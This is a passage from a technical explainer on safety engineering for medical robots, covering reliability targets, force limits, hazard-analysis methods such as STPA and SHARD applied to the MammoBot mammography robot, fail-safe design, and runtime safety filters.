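| 10,000 hours | PL a | none |
| 100,000 hours | PL b | SIL 1 |
| About 330,000 hours | PL c | SIL 1 |
| 1 million hours | PL d | SIL 2 |
| 10 million hours | PL e | SIL 3 |
| 100 million hours | none | SIL 4 |

Under ISO 13849, a designer chooses the performance level (PL) based on how badly the hazard could injure someone, how often people are exposed to it and whether they could avoid it. For a hazard that could cause serious injury and to which people are often exposed, the standard indicates PL d if they can usually get out of the way and PL e if they can't. The same robot arm could therefore need a stop function ten times more reliable beside a strapped-in patient than beside a factory worker.

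Meeting the hardware targets can be easier than making the rest of the safety argument. If a meal with the hypothetical feeding robot lasts half an hour, one hazardous situation in 10,000 meals is one in 5,000 hours. That is less demanding than PL a, the lowest level in the table.

However, these rates describe random hardware failures, such as a relay that sticks. Both standards address software faults mainly by prescribing how to develop and check the software. A force limiter's PL d rating therefore provides almost no evidence about the learned policy that the limiter restrains.

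Both standards also address common-cause failure. Under IEC 61508, designers estimate the share of failures that would disable several channels at once, such as the 5% above. Under ISO 13849, they score a redundant design on measures such as physical separation and the use of different technologies, and the design needs at least 65 points out of 100 to pass. The score is a judgement about good practice, so it cannot show whether the true share is 5% or 1%.

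Other industries set much stricter targets. The Johner Institute cites one failure in a billion operating hours for civil aviation and one in a trillion for railways, and says manufacturers usually meet these targets with redundant hardware. Copying those targets would make little sense for a patient who already faces far greater risks from the operation itself.

### Limits on force and pressure

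Factory standards set limits on accidental contact that engineers can measure directly. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, covers robots that work next to people without a fence. According to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, incorporates this specification. IDEC, a maker of industrial controls, explains that the first part of that edition also sorts robots into two classes by mass, force and speed, so that the safety requirements fit the danger.

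The 2025 standard distinguishes contact that clamps a body part from contact that pushes a body part that can still move away, according to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety firm. Pressure limits matter most for edges and narrow tools, and force limits for broad or padded surfaces. The 2016 specification allowed clamping forces of up to 65 newtons on the face, 110 on the abdomen and 140 on the hand. For most of the body, but not the head, it allowed twice as much force in brief contact that didn't clamp the body part.

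The pressure limits come largely from a study at the University of Mainz for the DGUV, Germany's statutory accident insurers. DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* describes tests on 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66, 40 of them metalworkers. According to DGUV's *Pain threshold map*, the researchers held each person in a rigid frame and pressed a probe against 29 places on the body with steadily increasing force until the pressure became painful.

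The median pain threshold at the chewing muscle was 15 newtons, but one person in ten felt pain at 9 newtons or less, and another one in ten only at 26 or more. The median peak pressure at the threshold was 66 newtons per square centimetre. The 2016 limit for the same muscle is 110 newtons per square centimetre, because the specification used the level at which about three-quarters of the volunteers had already felt pain. The limit therefore allows some pain even for healthy adults.

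In healthy people, pain seems to come well before injury. The Mainz team found 16 bruises in 12,047 measurements. They concluded that the thresholds were safe limits for clamping, but warned that the results "cannot readily be transferred to sick people".

Later work has the same gap. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* recruited adults aged 19 to 59 and excluded those with conditions such as diabetes, stroke or musculoskeletal disease. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* describes a clinical trial of impacts, also aimed at protecting workers. Excluding ill people is sensible when the experiment hurts and the aim is to protect a workforce, but it leaves out many of the people medical robots touch. The Mainz study found that age made little difference, but its oldest volunteer was 66, so it is weak evidence about pain thresholds in an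 85-year-old care-home resident.

The limits do not formally apply to patients either. The scope of ISO 10218-2 (ISO, 2025) excludes medical uses, healthcare, lifting people and places open to "non-working adults". Designers may still borrow the numbers because they have nothing better, but there are several reasons to be careful.

The main problem with using pain thresholds to set limits for patients is that they may be injured without first feeling pain. Osteoporosis weakens bone without making the skin above it more sensitive, and a paralysed or sedated patient may feel no pain at all. Fragile skin can also tear when a surface drags across it, which the Mainz tests didn't measure because their probe pressed straight in. Contact that lasts for hours can cause a pressure sore at far lower pressures than those at which a brief squeeze causes injury.

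Some limits also do not fit the task. None of the 29 test sites is inside the mouth, where a feeding robot puts its fork. A robot that lifts a 70-kilogram patient on two arms carries about 340 newtons on each, which is more than the specification's clamping limit for any part of the body. Wide padding can make that force comfortable, so the limit would rule out a gentle lift. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) makes the broader point that a care robot in a retirement home may present different hazards from a physically identical robot in a factory.

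For patients, designers would do better to start from the injury they want to prevent and the people most prone to it. That would require measurements on older and ill people, perhaps at forces well below those that cause pain, along with tests on tissue and bone.

### Compared with whom?

Weighing risk against benefit means asking what would happen without the robot. The average clinician is an obvious comparison, since a patient whose robot is equally safe seems no worse off. But clinicians' error rates are often unknown, and the comparison depends on which errors count. ROBODOC might have matched a surgeon on the shape of the cavity it cut, but its patients dislocated their hips much more often.

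A robot and a clinician with the same average error rate can also pose different risks. Clinicians make different mistakes, and a bad habit usually stays with one person. But every copy of a robot can share the same fault, which a software update could spread to hundreds of hospitals in a week. A robot that only matches the average clinician therefore carries an extra risk of injuring many patients in a short time.

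A robot can also be judged against the care the patient would get without it, since a robot that is worse than a good nurse could still be much better than no nurse. A person who needs help with eating may wait a long time for a busy caregiver, and Agler notes that autonomous devices could bring treatment to remote places where no expert is available.

This standard perversely tolerates the most errors where care is worst. A care home could even lower it by buying the robot and then cutting staff. The fair comparison is with the care patients would have received if nobody had bought the robot. The comparison also needs updating. Van Vroonhoven explains that manufacturers must keep checking whether safer technology has become available, so a risk that was acceptable at launch may not stay acceptable.

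A fixed ceiling on severe harm avoids this dependence on local care. The Johner Institute gives the example of a company policy that no device may create a risk of catastrophic harm, such as death, and notes that this could keep some devices off the market. Such a policy would rule out surgical robots, since even surgery by hand sometimes kills patients. A workable ceiling has to be above zero and differ between procedures, and whoever sets it would probably look to current care for a reasonable number. It is also hard to verify in trials that a device meets a very low ceiling.

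### Do people tolerate machine errors less?

Experiments suggest that people often judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than a person's. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants could bet on forecasts from either a statistical model or a person. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less willing to bet on it, even when they had seen it forecast better than the person. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019), people surveyed in China wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers.

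The preference is not universal. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm. The results may differ because these participants had not seen the algorithm fail. None of these experiments involved a robot touching a patient, so they can't be used to derive a multiplier for medical robots. But they suggest that one visible injury could make patients and staff reject a robot that is safer on average, a risk that Agler also lists.

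One view is that the tolerable rate of error should ignore people's reluctance to accept robots, because refusing a safer robot means more injuries. This argument is persuasive if the robot is safer for everyone. *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) found that people were reluctant to use automated care partly because they thought it would overlook what was unique about them. That worry could be correct for some patients, and a robot that is safer on average might not be safer for them.

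Suppose clinicians seriously injure ten in every 100,000 patients while drawing blood, whatever the patient's condition. A robot injures five in 100,000 of the 90% of patients with ordinary veins, and 40 in 100,000 of the 10% with fragile ones. Its average is 8.5, so it is safer than the clinicians overall but four times as dangerous for patients with fragile veins. If the hospital used the robot only for ordinary veins and left the rest to clinicians, the average would fall to 5.5.

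The people most at risk from a feeding robot are often those who need it most, so excluding them would remove much of its purpose. McDermid and colleagues propose an explicit ethical argument, covering benefit, harm, human autonomy and fairness, to help decide what counts as acceptably safe. They acknowledge that their method does not determine precisely how much evidence a safety case needs.

It seems most defensible to set a maximum rate of severe harm for each identifiable group of patients, and to require that the robot improve on the care that group would otherwise receive. A manufacturer could still accept a higher rate of minor failures, such as dropped food, if users find the trade worthwhile. However, each group needs its own evidence, and the frailest group will usually be the smallest and the hardest to study.

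## How are hazards found before the robot meets a patient?

A manufacturer can set limits only for hazardous situations that somebody has thought of. Engineers usually list these situations on paper, often before the robot exists, and have developed several methods to avoid relying on imagination alone.

### Fault trees and failure mode analysis

Fault tree analysis works back from an accident. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, trace it to work at Bell Laboratories on the Minuteman missile in the early 1960s. The analyst writes the accident at the top of a page, asks which events could cause it, and joins them with AND if all are needed or OR if any one is enough. The analyst then repeats this for each event until only basic ones remain, such as a broken sensor. The finished tree shows the smallest combinations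 of basic events that would cause the accident. For example, a feeding robot might press too hard if its force sensor sticks and its clutch jams, which means two defences have to fail. If the tree shows that a camera error alone could cause the same accident, the design needs another defence against that error.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst works forward from each component, listing the ways it could fail and what would happen next. The team then scores each failure for severity, likelihood and how hard it is to detect, usually from 1 to 10, and multiplies the three scores to get a "risk priority number".

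*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) explains that multiplying the scores is dubious because they only put failures in order. A failure scored 3 for severity, 8 for likelihood and 8 for detection gets 192, and so does one scored 8, 3 and 8. If both become one point more severe, the first total rises by 64 and the second by only 24. A team that sorted its work by these totals could fix frequent bruises before rare fractures.

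Both methods start from something going wrong, so they tend to miss accidents in which every part works as designed. The feeding robot that kept advancing during a spasm, for example, had no broken parts. An analyst could add "the head moves forward" to a fault tree, but the method doesn't prompt them to.

### The MammoBot workflow

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) uses two methods that do prompt analysts to consider such cases. It analyses MammoBot, a two-armed robot that the University of York is developing for breast screening. Women must hold awkward postures during a mammography X-ray. Some women with weak upper bodies cannot, and staff cannot hold them because of the radiation. MammoBot puts a shaped support under each of the patient's arms and holds her in position while the staff stand clear. Sensors at the robot's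 wrists measure force, and thermal sensors track her posture without recording an identifiable picture.

The robot has to hold and guide the patient, sometimes into uncomfortable positions, so it cannot withdraw whenever it touches her. She would also meet it only about once every three years, so she would have little chance to get used to it.

The team first mapped the whole session with radiographers, radiologists, roboticists and prospective users, and consulted the Spinal Injuries Association, a charity. In this map, the robot first checks itself and works out which of three X-ray views comes next. It measures the patient's posture, which the radiographer confirms, and plans a path for its arms, which the radiographer approves. The arms slowly move the patient into position and make small corrections, and the radiographer takes the X-ray. The sequence repeats for each view, and at the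 end the arms relax so that the patient can move. The map has eight boxes for actions and ten for decisions, such as whether the patient is all right to continue.

### SHARD

Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD) adapts an older method called HAZOP, in which a team examines a system with guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse". The York team applied SHARD's five guide words to each box on its map. For each plausible deviation, the team wrote down the causes, the effects, the existing protection and a recommended change, and rated the hazard high, medium, low or "annoyance". Radiographers, roboticists, computer scientists and legal experts took part.

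| Guide word | What it means for a robot | Example from MammoBot | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | It does not act when it should | Speech recognition misses the patient's "stop" and the arms keep moving | High |
| Commission | It acts when it should not | The arms relax while the patient is still relying on them | High |
| Early | It acts too soon | The arms start to move before anyone has confirmed that the patient is ready | High |
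| Late | It acts too late | The software takes too long to plan a path | Annoyance |
| Value | It acts with the wrong amount or content | A mix-up of units makes the arms push too hard or reach too far | High |

The analysis produced 77 deviations, and the team rated 33 of them high. Seven of the 12 "early" deviations were rated high, compared with two of the 14 "late" ones, and ten of the late ones were rated as annoyances. The two late deviations rated high were delays in detecting a fault and in processing a request to stop. MammoBot should therefore err on the side of acting late in nearly everything except detecting faults and stopping.

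Some of the "annoyances" may be worse than they look. Several leave the patient waiting in a position she finds hard to bear. Apparently, no patients took part in the SHARD analysis. Stefanakos and colleagues concede that a single category is too crude for harms such as distress or loss of dignity, and that small frustrations can build up.

### STPA

The second method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), comes from Nancy Leveson, who also reconstructed the Therac-25 accidents. It treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even if no component has failed. The analyst first identifies the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. The analyst next draws a diagram of who or what controls what, showing the commands and feedback that pass between them, and then asks when each command would be unsafe.

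Take the command that relaxes MammoBot's arms:

- If the software withholds it, the patient stays in the robot's grip and tires.
- If the software gives it while she is leaning on the arms, she may lose her balance.
- If it comes too early, the staff may not have reached her yet.
- If it stops too soon, the arms may stay half rigid and leave her partly held.

Finally, the analyst looks for reasons the command could go wrong. The sensors might report a stable posture when the patient has slumped, or the radiographer might misread the display. Each reason leads to a design constraint, for example that the arms may relax only once the patient is supporting her own weight or a member of staff is supporting it for her.

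The York team applied STPA only to people's commands and actions, because SHARD had already covered technical faults. The team found 35 unsafe actions and seven general errors that could occur at any stage, such as trusting the automation too much. A radiographer might accept the posture reading before the patient has settled, approve a path without checking its safety margins, or trigger the X-ray before the posture is stable. A patient might fail to mention pain, or move away before the arms have reached a safe resting position. Most of the causes are ordinary, such as time pressure, fear, unclear instructions and too many alerts.

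Applying STPA only to people is defensible for MammoBot, since a radiographer approves each path. It would be a serious gap for a robot with more autonomy, because the software would give the most important commands. SHARD partly fills this gap, but it does not examine the software's model of the patient or why that model might be wrong. *Safe human–robot interaction in medical robotics* (Georgilas, Dagnino and Dogramadzi, 2017) describes an earlier STPA of a robot for fracture surgery, which also focuses on hazards caused by the human in the loop.

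### What the analysis changed

Before the analysis, the team had written 19 requirements for MammoBot. It amended all 19 and added eight more.

| Original requirement | What the team added |
|---|---|
| Respond to the radiographer's commands within one second | The robot must first confirm that the system and the patient are ready and the posture is valid, and the one-second limit applies after that |
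| Adjust the supports under the patient's arms | No adjustment while the posture reading is uncertain or someone has interrupted, and no manual override may bypass the safety constraints |
| Hold the posture to within 5 millimetres | The posture must first be stable for a minimum time, and the robot pauses if it becomes unstable |
| Keep the required posture during X-rays | The X-ray stays disabled until the posture is stable, the arms are still and the patient is ready, all at the same time |
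| None | After an interruption, a fault or an unexpected movement, the robot checks the posture, path and patient again before it continues |

The amended design also has a "safety executive", a supervising function that checks the posture, path, patient and X-ray conditions before any movement or exposure. Nobody can bypass it, because a radiographer who skips a check when rushed, as in the STPA results, could also override one.

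A check that nobody can bypass has to be right, though. If something blocks the thermal sensors while the arms are holding a patient, the radiographer may need to move the arms just when the rule forbids it. Another amendment makes the arms relax automatically if the robot detects discomfort, yet the SHARD table gives a high rating to relaxing them while the patient still relies on them. A second round of SHARD on the amended workflow might expose such conflicts, but Stefanakos and colleagues do not report one. What the arms should do instead depends on which states are safe, the subject of the next section.

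The study's main finding is that many hazards came from mismatched timing, premature actions and misread system states rather than broken components. This partly reflects the methods, because two of SHARD's five guide words are about timing, and an STPA that covers only people will mostly find things that people do. The study therefore cannot show what share of MammoBot's future accidents would involve timing. The finding is still plausible, because the Therac-25 and MONARCH problems were of the same kind.

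The two methods added different things. Stefanakos and colleagues credit STPA alone with four of the amendments and three of the new requirements, including one that makes the robot show when its reading of the posture is still provisional. They credit SHARD alone with ten amendments and three new requirements. But the same project team carried out both analyses, so some of the difference may come from its decision to divide the work between the two methods.

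Stefanakos and colleagues did this analysis on paper. MammoBot is an early prototype that its developers have tried on a weighted mannequin and a member of the research team, but not on patients. The hazard ratings are qualitative, and nobody has yet tested whether the new requirements work. They therefore present their results as inputs to later testing, not as evidence that the robot is safe. The requirements could support a safety case only after tests showed that the robot meets them.

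### Learning from use

In some recent analyses of radiotherapy machines, the analysts could learn from people who were using the machine, which MammoBot's analysts could not do. These machines move a beam and do not hold the patient, but like MammoBot, they adapt to the patient's body. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy* (2026) describes an STPA of a machine that adjusts to movement during treatment. Four medical physicists led the analysis, working mainly with two physicists and two radiation therapists from a hospital that had recently installed two of the machines.

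*Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* (2025) describes a hazard analysis that began before the hospital had treated anyone on the new machine and continued through the first year of treatments, using what the team learned from them. MammoBot's developers could likewise update their analysis during their first trials, when they will be able to see whether patients really do move early or keep quiet about pain.

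### Do different teams find the same hazards?

Nobody can verify before a robot is in use that an analysis has found every way the robot could cause harm. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, calls this inherent to safety work and adds that five experienced engineers would draw five different fault trees for the same system. Researchers can still compare hazard lists from separate teams or check a list against later incidents.

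*Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) compares the hazard lists of two contractors competing to supply the same equipment to the UK Ministry of Defence. Halfway through the assessment phase, one contractor had listed 45 hazards and the other 33, with only 22 in common. One had missed excessive vibration and the other inadequate ventilation. By the end of the phase, the lists had 40 and 41 hazards, with 35 in common.

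The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both teams missed. Biologists use the same method to count animals: they tag some, release them, and see what share of the next catch has tags. If the two teams work independently, the estimated total is:

(hazards found by team 1 × hazards found by team 2) ÷ hazards found by both

At the end of the phase, the estimated total was 40 × 41 ÷ 35, or about 47 hazards. The teams had together found 46, which would leave one undiscovered, and each team alone had found 85% to 88% of the estimated total. Halfway through, the same formula gave a total of about 68, of which the teams had found 67% and 49%.

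These estimates are probably optimistic. Obvious hazards tend to appear on both lists, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too small. A hazard that neither team could have imagined does not affect the calculation. The contractors also disagreed about how much harm the shared hazards could do. They gave the same severity to 23 of the 35, but for two hazards one contractor wrote "negligible" and the other "catastrophic". Some of these differences were reasonable. For instance, one design used more toxic materials.

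FMEA did less well when checked against recorded incidents. Shebl and colleagues studied two hospital teams that had used it to examine how staff gave two antibiotics. Over three years, the hospitals' incident database recorded 22 relevant incidents, of which only 13 were of a type the teams had foreseen. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported problem. "Omission" is the first of SHARD's guide words, so a team using SHARD would at least have had to consider whether a dose could be omitted. Hospital databases capture only a small proportion of incidents, which limits the comparison.

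### Is one method more complete than another?

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) makes the strongest claim for any of these methods, that including software and human operators ensures that an analysis covers "all potential causal factors in losses". In 2014, the Finnish research centre VTT reported that STPA had found faults that traditional methods had missed, but wanted more independent experience with it.

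Abdulkhaleq and Wagner provide some of that independent evidence. They had 21 students, in three groups, apply fault trees, FMEA and STPA to the software of a train door, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. STPA produced 44% of the safety requirements, FMEA 33% and fault trees 23%. STPA also covered more types of requirement but took longer, averaging 116 minutes, compared with 94 for FMEA and 88 for fault trees.

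Those percentages add up to 100, which suggests that the researchers did not merge duplicate requirements from different techniques. STPA produced the longest lists, but the percentages don't measure how much of the real danger any list covered. The participants were students with little experience of safety analysis, so professionals might get different results.

STPA's results also depend on the control structure diagram that analysts draw first. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, note that analysts with different perspectives draw different diagrams, which changes the rest of the analysis. They found that fixed steps for drawing the diagram helped. *PHAs at Identical Plants* (2019) reports that HAZOP teams, despite using guide words, can also reach different results for nominally identical plants, partly because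 they judge likelihood and consequences differently.

Experienced analysts do not always find more hazards. In earlier experiments that Caseley and colleagues summarise, the most experienced analyst in one case found the fewest. Lack of time can also stop an analysis from being completed. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (2026) reports on 19 proposals to use FMEA in hospital care for children and adolescents. Staff completed eight, and seven of the other 11 failed because the participants did not have time.

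It therefore seems sensible to have a second team, ideally including patients or carers, analyse the same robot without seeing the first team's list. This would take little work compared with a clinical trial, and the overlap between the two lists would give at least a rough idea of how many hazards are missing. MammoBot's developers combined two methods, which probably widened the search, but they have no second list for comparison.

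### Hazard analyses drafted by AI

Language models can now draft these analyses in minutes, so producing a second list takes much less work. The drafts vary widely. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) had models from five companies carry out STPA on systems that included an infusion pump. The number of unsafe control actions ranged from 45 to 183 per system. Their software made every model consider all four kinds of unsafe action for each command, so much of the spread presumably came from the number of controllers and commands in each model's diagram. Diemert and Weber found the same weakness in human analysts.

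Siddique also cites a study in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 proposed. Current models probably do better, but even with a more accurate draft, his main worry is that people who read it first will spend their time checking it instead of looking for what it left out. For example, a draft for a robot for elderly people might concentrate on collisions and mechanical faults and overlook how someone with dementia would react to the arm.

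Siddique recommends that people finish their own analysis before they ask a model to look for gaps. His argument is theoretical, and his estimate that reviewers spend 60% to 70% of their effort on checking does not come from an experiment. But the advice takes little effort to follow, and it preserves the independence that makes a second list useful.

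## What should the robot do when something fails?

Most factory robots respond to a serious fault by stopping, which is usually safe because nobody is relying on the robot for support. A robot that acts on a patient may be carrying the patient's weight or have a blade inside them when the fault occurs, so stopping can injure them. For example, if MammoBot's sensors fail while it is supporting a woman, it should not keep moving or relax its arms.

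The robot often has to respond without human help. Agler warns that a machine's error may take effect before the user can interrupt it. A spoon moving at 0.3 metres per second covers the last 5 centimetres to the face in about 0.17 seconds, less time than most people need to react to a surprise.

### Safe states for five tasks

The two simplest responses to a fault are to freeze and to go limp. Either can injure a patient, depending on the task.

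| Task | Danger if the robot freezes | Danger if it goes limp | Safer response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A needle in a vein | The patient moves and the rigid needle tears the vein | The needle sags or drags | Stop advancing, move with the patient's arm, then withdraw along the line of entry |
| A patient held upright | The patient tires and cannot sit down | The patient falls | Keep holding, then lower the patient slowly onto a seat |
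| A cut in progress | Breathing pushes tissue against the blade | The instrument drops, or a clamp opens and a vessel bleeds | Switch off the blade at once, keep any clamp closed and back out only if the way is clear |
| A walking exoskeleton | The wearer topples in mid-step | The wearer's knees buckle | Finish the step, put both feet down and lock the knees |
| A spoon at the lips | The patient cannot push the spoon away | The spoon drops, which is usually a minor harm | Back away if the spoon is outside the mouth; if it is inside, yield to the head's movement and then withdraw slowly |

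The safer responses follow from the mechanics of each task, but developers would still have to test them. Several also require a person to help, for instance by pressing on the vein after the needle comes out.

The safe state can also change within a task. An exoskeleton can stop while both feet are on the ground, but not half a second later, in mid-step. The robot has to keep track of which phase of the task it is in, and the fault may destroy that information. If a feeding robot's camera fails, the robot can no longer see whether the spoon has entered the mouth. A sensible precaution is to plan how the robot will reach a safe state before each risky phase, and to store that plan where a camera fault cannot affect it.

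### Fail-safe and fail-operational robots

A fail-safe robot goes to a safe state after a fault, while a fail-operational one continues the essential part of its task. A feeding robot can be fail-safe for most of a meal, because abandoning a mouthful does little harm. A robot holding a patient upright has to be fail-operational, because it has no safe state until the patient is sitting down. An exoskeleton needs to keep working only for the second or so it takes to finish a step.

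Fail-operational design is expensive, so keeping the essential part small helps. Medical device standards define essential performance as clinical performance whose loss would create unacceptable risk. For the robot holding the patient, bearing weight is essential but correcting posture is not. A mechanical lock could bear the weight even if all the software crashed.

Robots in other fields face the same problem. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, describes a drone that inspects underground mines, where it may lose its signal. Its developers focused on making sure it could still retrace its path and land safely after a failure.

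The most detailed official advice for medical devices is the FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023). It covers devices that measure something in the body and adjust treatment automatically, such as ventilators and insulin pumps. When such a device detects a fault, it stops adjusting treatment automatically and enters a fallback mode. In the guidance's example, a sensor comes loose from a drug-delivery device, which alerts the user and continues to deliver the drug at a preset level. This is fail-operational behaviour, and it makes sense because stopping some drugs suddenly would be dangerous.

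The FDA asks manufacturers to consider how quickly the user can react, and to make sure the fallback mode does not interfere with someone taking over. The device should show why it changed mode and how much of the drug it has already delivered. Before it resumes automatic control, it should prompt the user for any treatment given in the meantime. The guidance also recommends fixed limits that the control algorithm cannot exceed. For example, an anaesthesia machine should never deliver gas with less than 21% oxygen.

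Most of this advice would also suit robot arms, although the guidance was not written for them. The drug example needs more care because a steady infusion rate may remain reasonable for several minutes, while an arm that kept moving at its last speed after losing its camera could hit the patient in under a second. It would make more sense for an arm to hold its last safe position, or to keep bearing the weight it was carrying before the fault.

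### How an arm stops

IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. Universal Robots, which makes industrial robot arms, describes what each category is for, and its *Glossary* explains how the arm moves.

| Category | What the arm does | Motor power | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its planned path | Cut immediately | A fault, or a breach of a safety limit |
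| 1 | The arm slows down under control along its path | Cut once the arm is still | Emergency stop |
| 2 | The arm slows down under control and holds its position | Stays on | Protective stop, from which staff can restart the robot |

A category 0 stop depends on the fewest working parts because it needs no controller. It is also the roughest, and an arm that leaves its path with a fork in someone's mouth could injure them. A category 1 stop avoids this but needs the controller and motors, which may be what failed. A category 2 stop can keep a patient upright, but the motors still have power, so a software fault could move the arm again.

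Cutting the power is not enough to stop a robot arm. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Subfunction* explains that the joints keep turning through inertia, so the brakes must act at the same time. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* describes the function that removes a motor's torque as a way to prevent an unintended start, not to stop a moving motor. Gravity will also pull down any load the arm is holding until the brakes engage. A load that fell freely for 0.1 seconds would drop about 5 centimetres. Friction in the gears would reduce the drop, but a frail patient might still be hurt.

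Many arms have brakes that need electricity to stay open, so springs close them when the power fails, locking the arm. A patient leaning on the arm needs this, but it is much less suitable with a needle in a vein or a spoon in the mouth, because a locked arm cannot yield when the patient moves. A designer can avoid this problem by balancing the arm's weight with springs, so that it stays up without locked joints, or by fitting a soft spoon or a clutch that slips.

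An arm can also yield under software control, by measuring the force on it and moving away as a spring would. The feeding robot in *Embodiment Meets Environment* (2026) switches to such a controller when it passes food to the mouth, and makes an emergency stop if the force exceeds a preset limit. These two protections could conflict, because if the emergency stop locks the joints, the arm will stop yielding just when the force is highest. A slipping clutch avoids this problem because it yields without power or software.

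### One fault at a time

IEC 60601-1, the main safety standard for electrical medical equipment, requires a device to pose no unacceptable risk when any single fault occurs. According to Intertek's *Single Fault Condition* (2011), testers use the risk analysis to decide which faults to test and apply them one at a time. They can simulate a fault physically or work through it in theory. 601help's *Ask the Expert*, an advice page about the standard, gives short circuits, locked motors and blocked air vents as examples. It also says the device does not have to remain safe after two or more independent faults.

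A feeding robot needs another way to limit force if its force sensor sticks. A second sensor is a common solution, but the number of sensors a robot needs depends on what it must do after a failure. If two sensors disagree, the robot can detect that one is wrong but not which one. That is enough for a fail-safe robot, which can back away. A robot holding a patient upright has to carry on, so it needs a third sensor or some other way to identify the faulty one.

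A hidden fault can defeat this arrangement. Suppose a feeding robot relies on a force sensor and a slipping clutch, and each breaks on average once in 1,000 days. If staff test the clutch every morning and repair it when needed, the chance that both break on any given day is about one in a million. If they do this only once a year, the clutch will be broken about one-sixth of the time, and about once in 6,000 days the sensor will break while the clutch is already broken. Daily testing therefore makes it more than 100 times rarer for both to be broken at once.

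Like fault trees, the single-fault rule works better for broken parts than for bad decisions. When a learned policy misclassifies a spasm as a bite, there may be no part a tester can disconnect to reproduce the error. Designers therefore add software that checks the policy's actions before the robot carries them out.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

In the Simplex design, a complex controller runs the robot, and a simpler, verified one can take over. *GURU* (2026) credits the idea to a 2001 paper by Sha and notes that engineers have since applied it to aircraft and spacecraft. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), Simplex was originally meant to let engineers test new controllers safely and update control software while a system was running.

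In a feeding robot, the complex controller could be a learned policy that chooses how to bring the spoon to the mouth. The simple controller might only be able to back the spoon out along the path it has just taken. It could not feed anyone, but it only has to restore safety. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this difference fundamental to Simplex, because a backup with only that job can be simple enough to verify.

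A runtime monitor selects which controller runs the robot. Many times a second, it checks whether the backup could still reach a safe state after the policy's next action. If it could, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, the backup takes over immediately, because switching once the spoon is already pressing too hard would be too late.

The backup therefore limits where the policy can operate. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point out that the complex controller can operate only where engineers have certified that the backup can recover. In an exoskeleton, a backup that puts the raised foot straight down might work early in a step but not once the wearer's weight has moved forward, so one backup may not be enough for the whole step.

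Jäger and colleagues address this by preparing several backups and switching between them as conditions change. In their tests on path-following for mobile robots, the system stayed safe when they injected faults and when the complex controller was a learned policy. But a wheeled robot is much easier to predict than a person walking in an exoskeleton, so certifying backups for the exoskeleton would be harder.

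### Control barrier functions

Simplex replaces the whole controller, whereas a control barrier function can correct one command at a time. The designer first defines a safety measure, h(x), where x is the state of the system, such as the positions and speeds of the robot and the patient. It is positive when the state is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. Kim, Iturrate and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Ensured Control Framework for Robotic Endoscopic Task Automation*, simulated a robot that cuts around tumours in the gut. To avoid cutting into a tumour, they defined h(x) as the distance from the tool to the tumour's centre minus a safe radius.

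The filter then permits only actions that satisfy:

dh/dt ≥ −a(h)

The left side, dh/dt, is the rate at which the safety measure changes. The designer chooses the function a on the right, which is zero when h is zero and grows as h grows. The measure can therefore fall quickly when the robot is far from the limit, but only slowly when it is close, and not at all once h reaches zero.

For example, suppose h is the distance to a blood vessel and a(h) is 2h per second. The tool may approach at up to 20 centimetres per second when it is 10 centimetres away, but at only 2 when it is 1 centimetre away. When h is zero, the tool can move only sideways or back. If h starts at or above zero, the robot will keep it at or above zero, as long as its model of the motion is correct and a permitted action always exists.

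If the policy outputs a forbidden command, u_policy, the filter replaces it with the closest permitted one. This is the command u that minimises (u − u_policy)² while satisfying the inequality. A tool heading straight for a vessel may therefore move around it and continue.

The choice of a(h) determines how cautious the robot is. Hu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *SSP*, tested a filter for surgical robots in which a(h) was a multiple of h. When they raised the multiple from 5 to 25, the average safety margin fell from 9.9 to 4.8 centimetres.

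Robots in contact with people may need to satisfy several safety constraints, or barriers, at once, and these can conflict. A rehabilitation robot might be unable to move in a way that both protects the patient's knee and keeps its arm away from the patient's chest. In *Control Barrier Functions Solved with Hierarchical Quadratic Programming*, Luo, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026) ranked the constraints so that less important ones give way first, and tested the method on a real robot arm. Clinicians should help set the ranking for robots that treat patients, because it determines which injury to risk.

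### How fast may a spoon approach?

Suppose a spoon is 5 centimetres from a patient's face. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and can then slow down at 2 metres per second squared. If its speed is v metres per second, it travels 0.1v metres before braking starts and v²/(2 × 2), or v²/4, while braking. To stop in time, it must satisfy:

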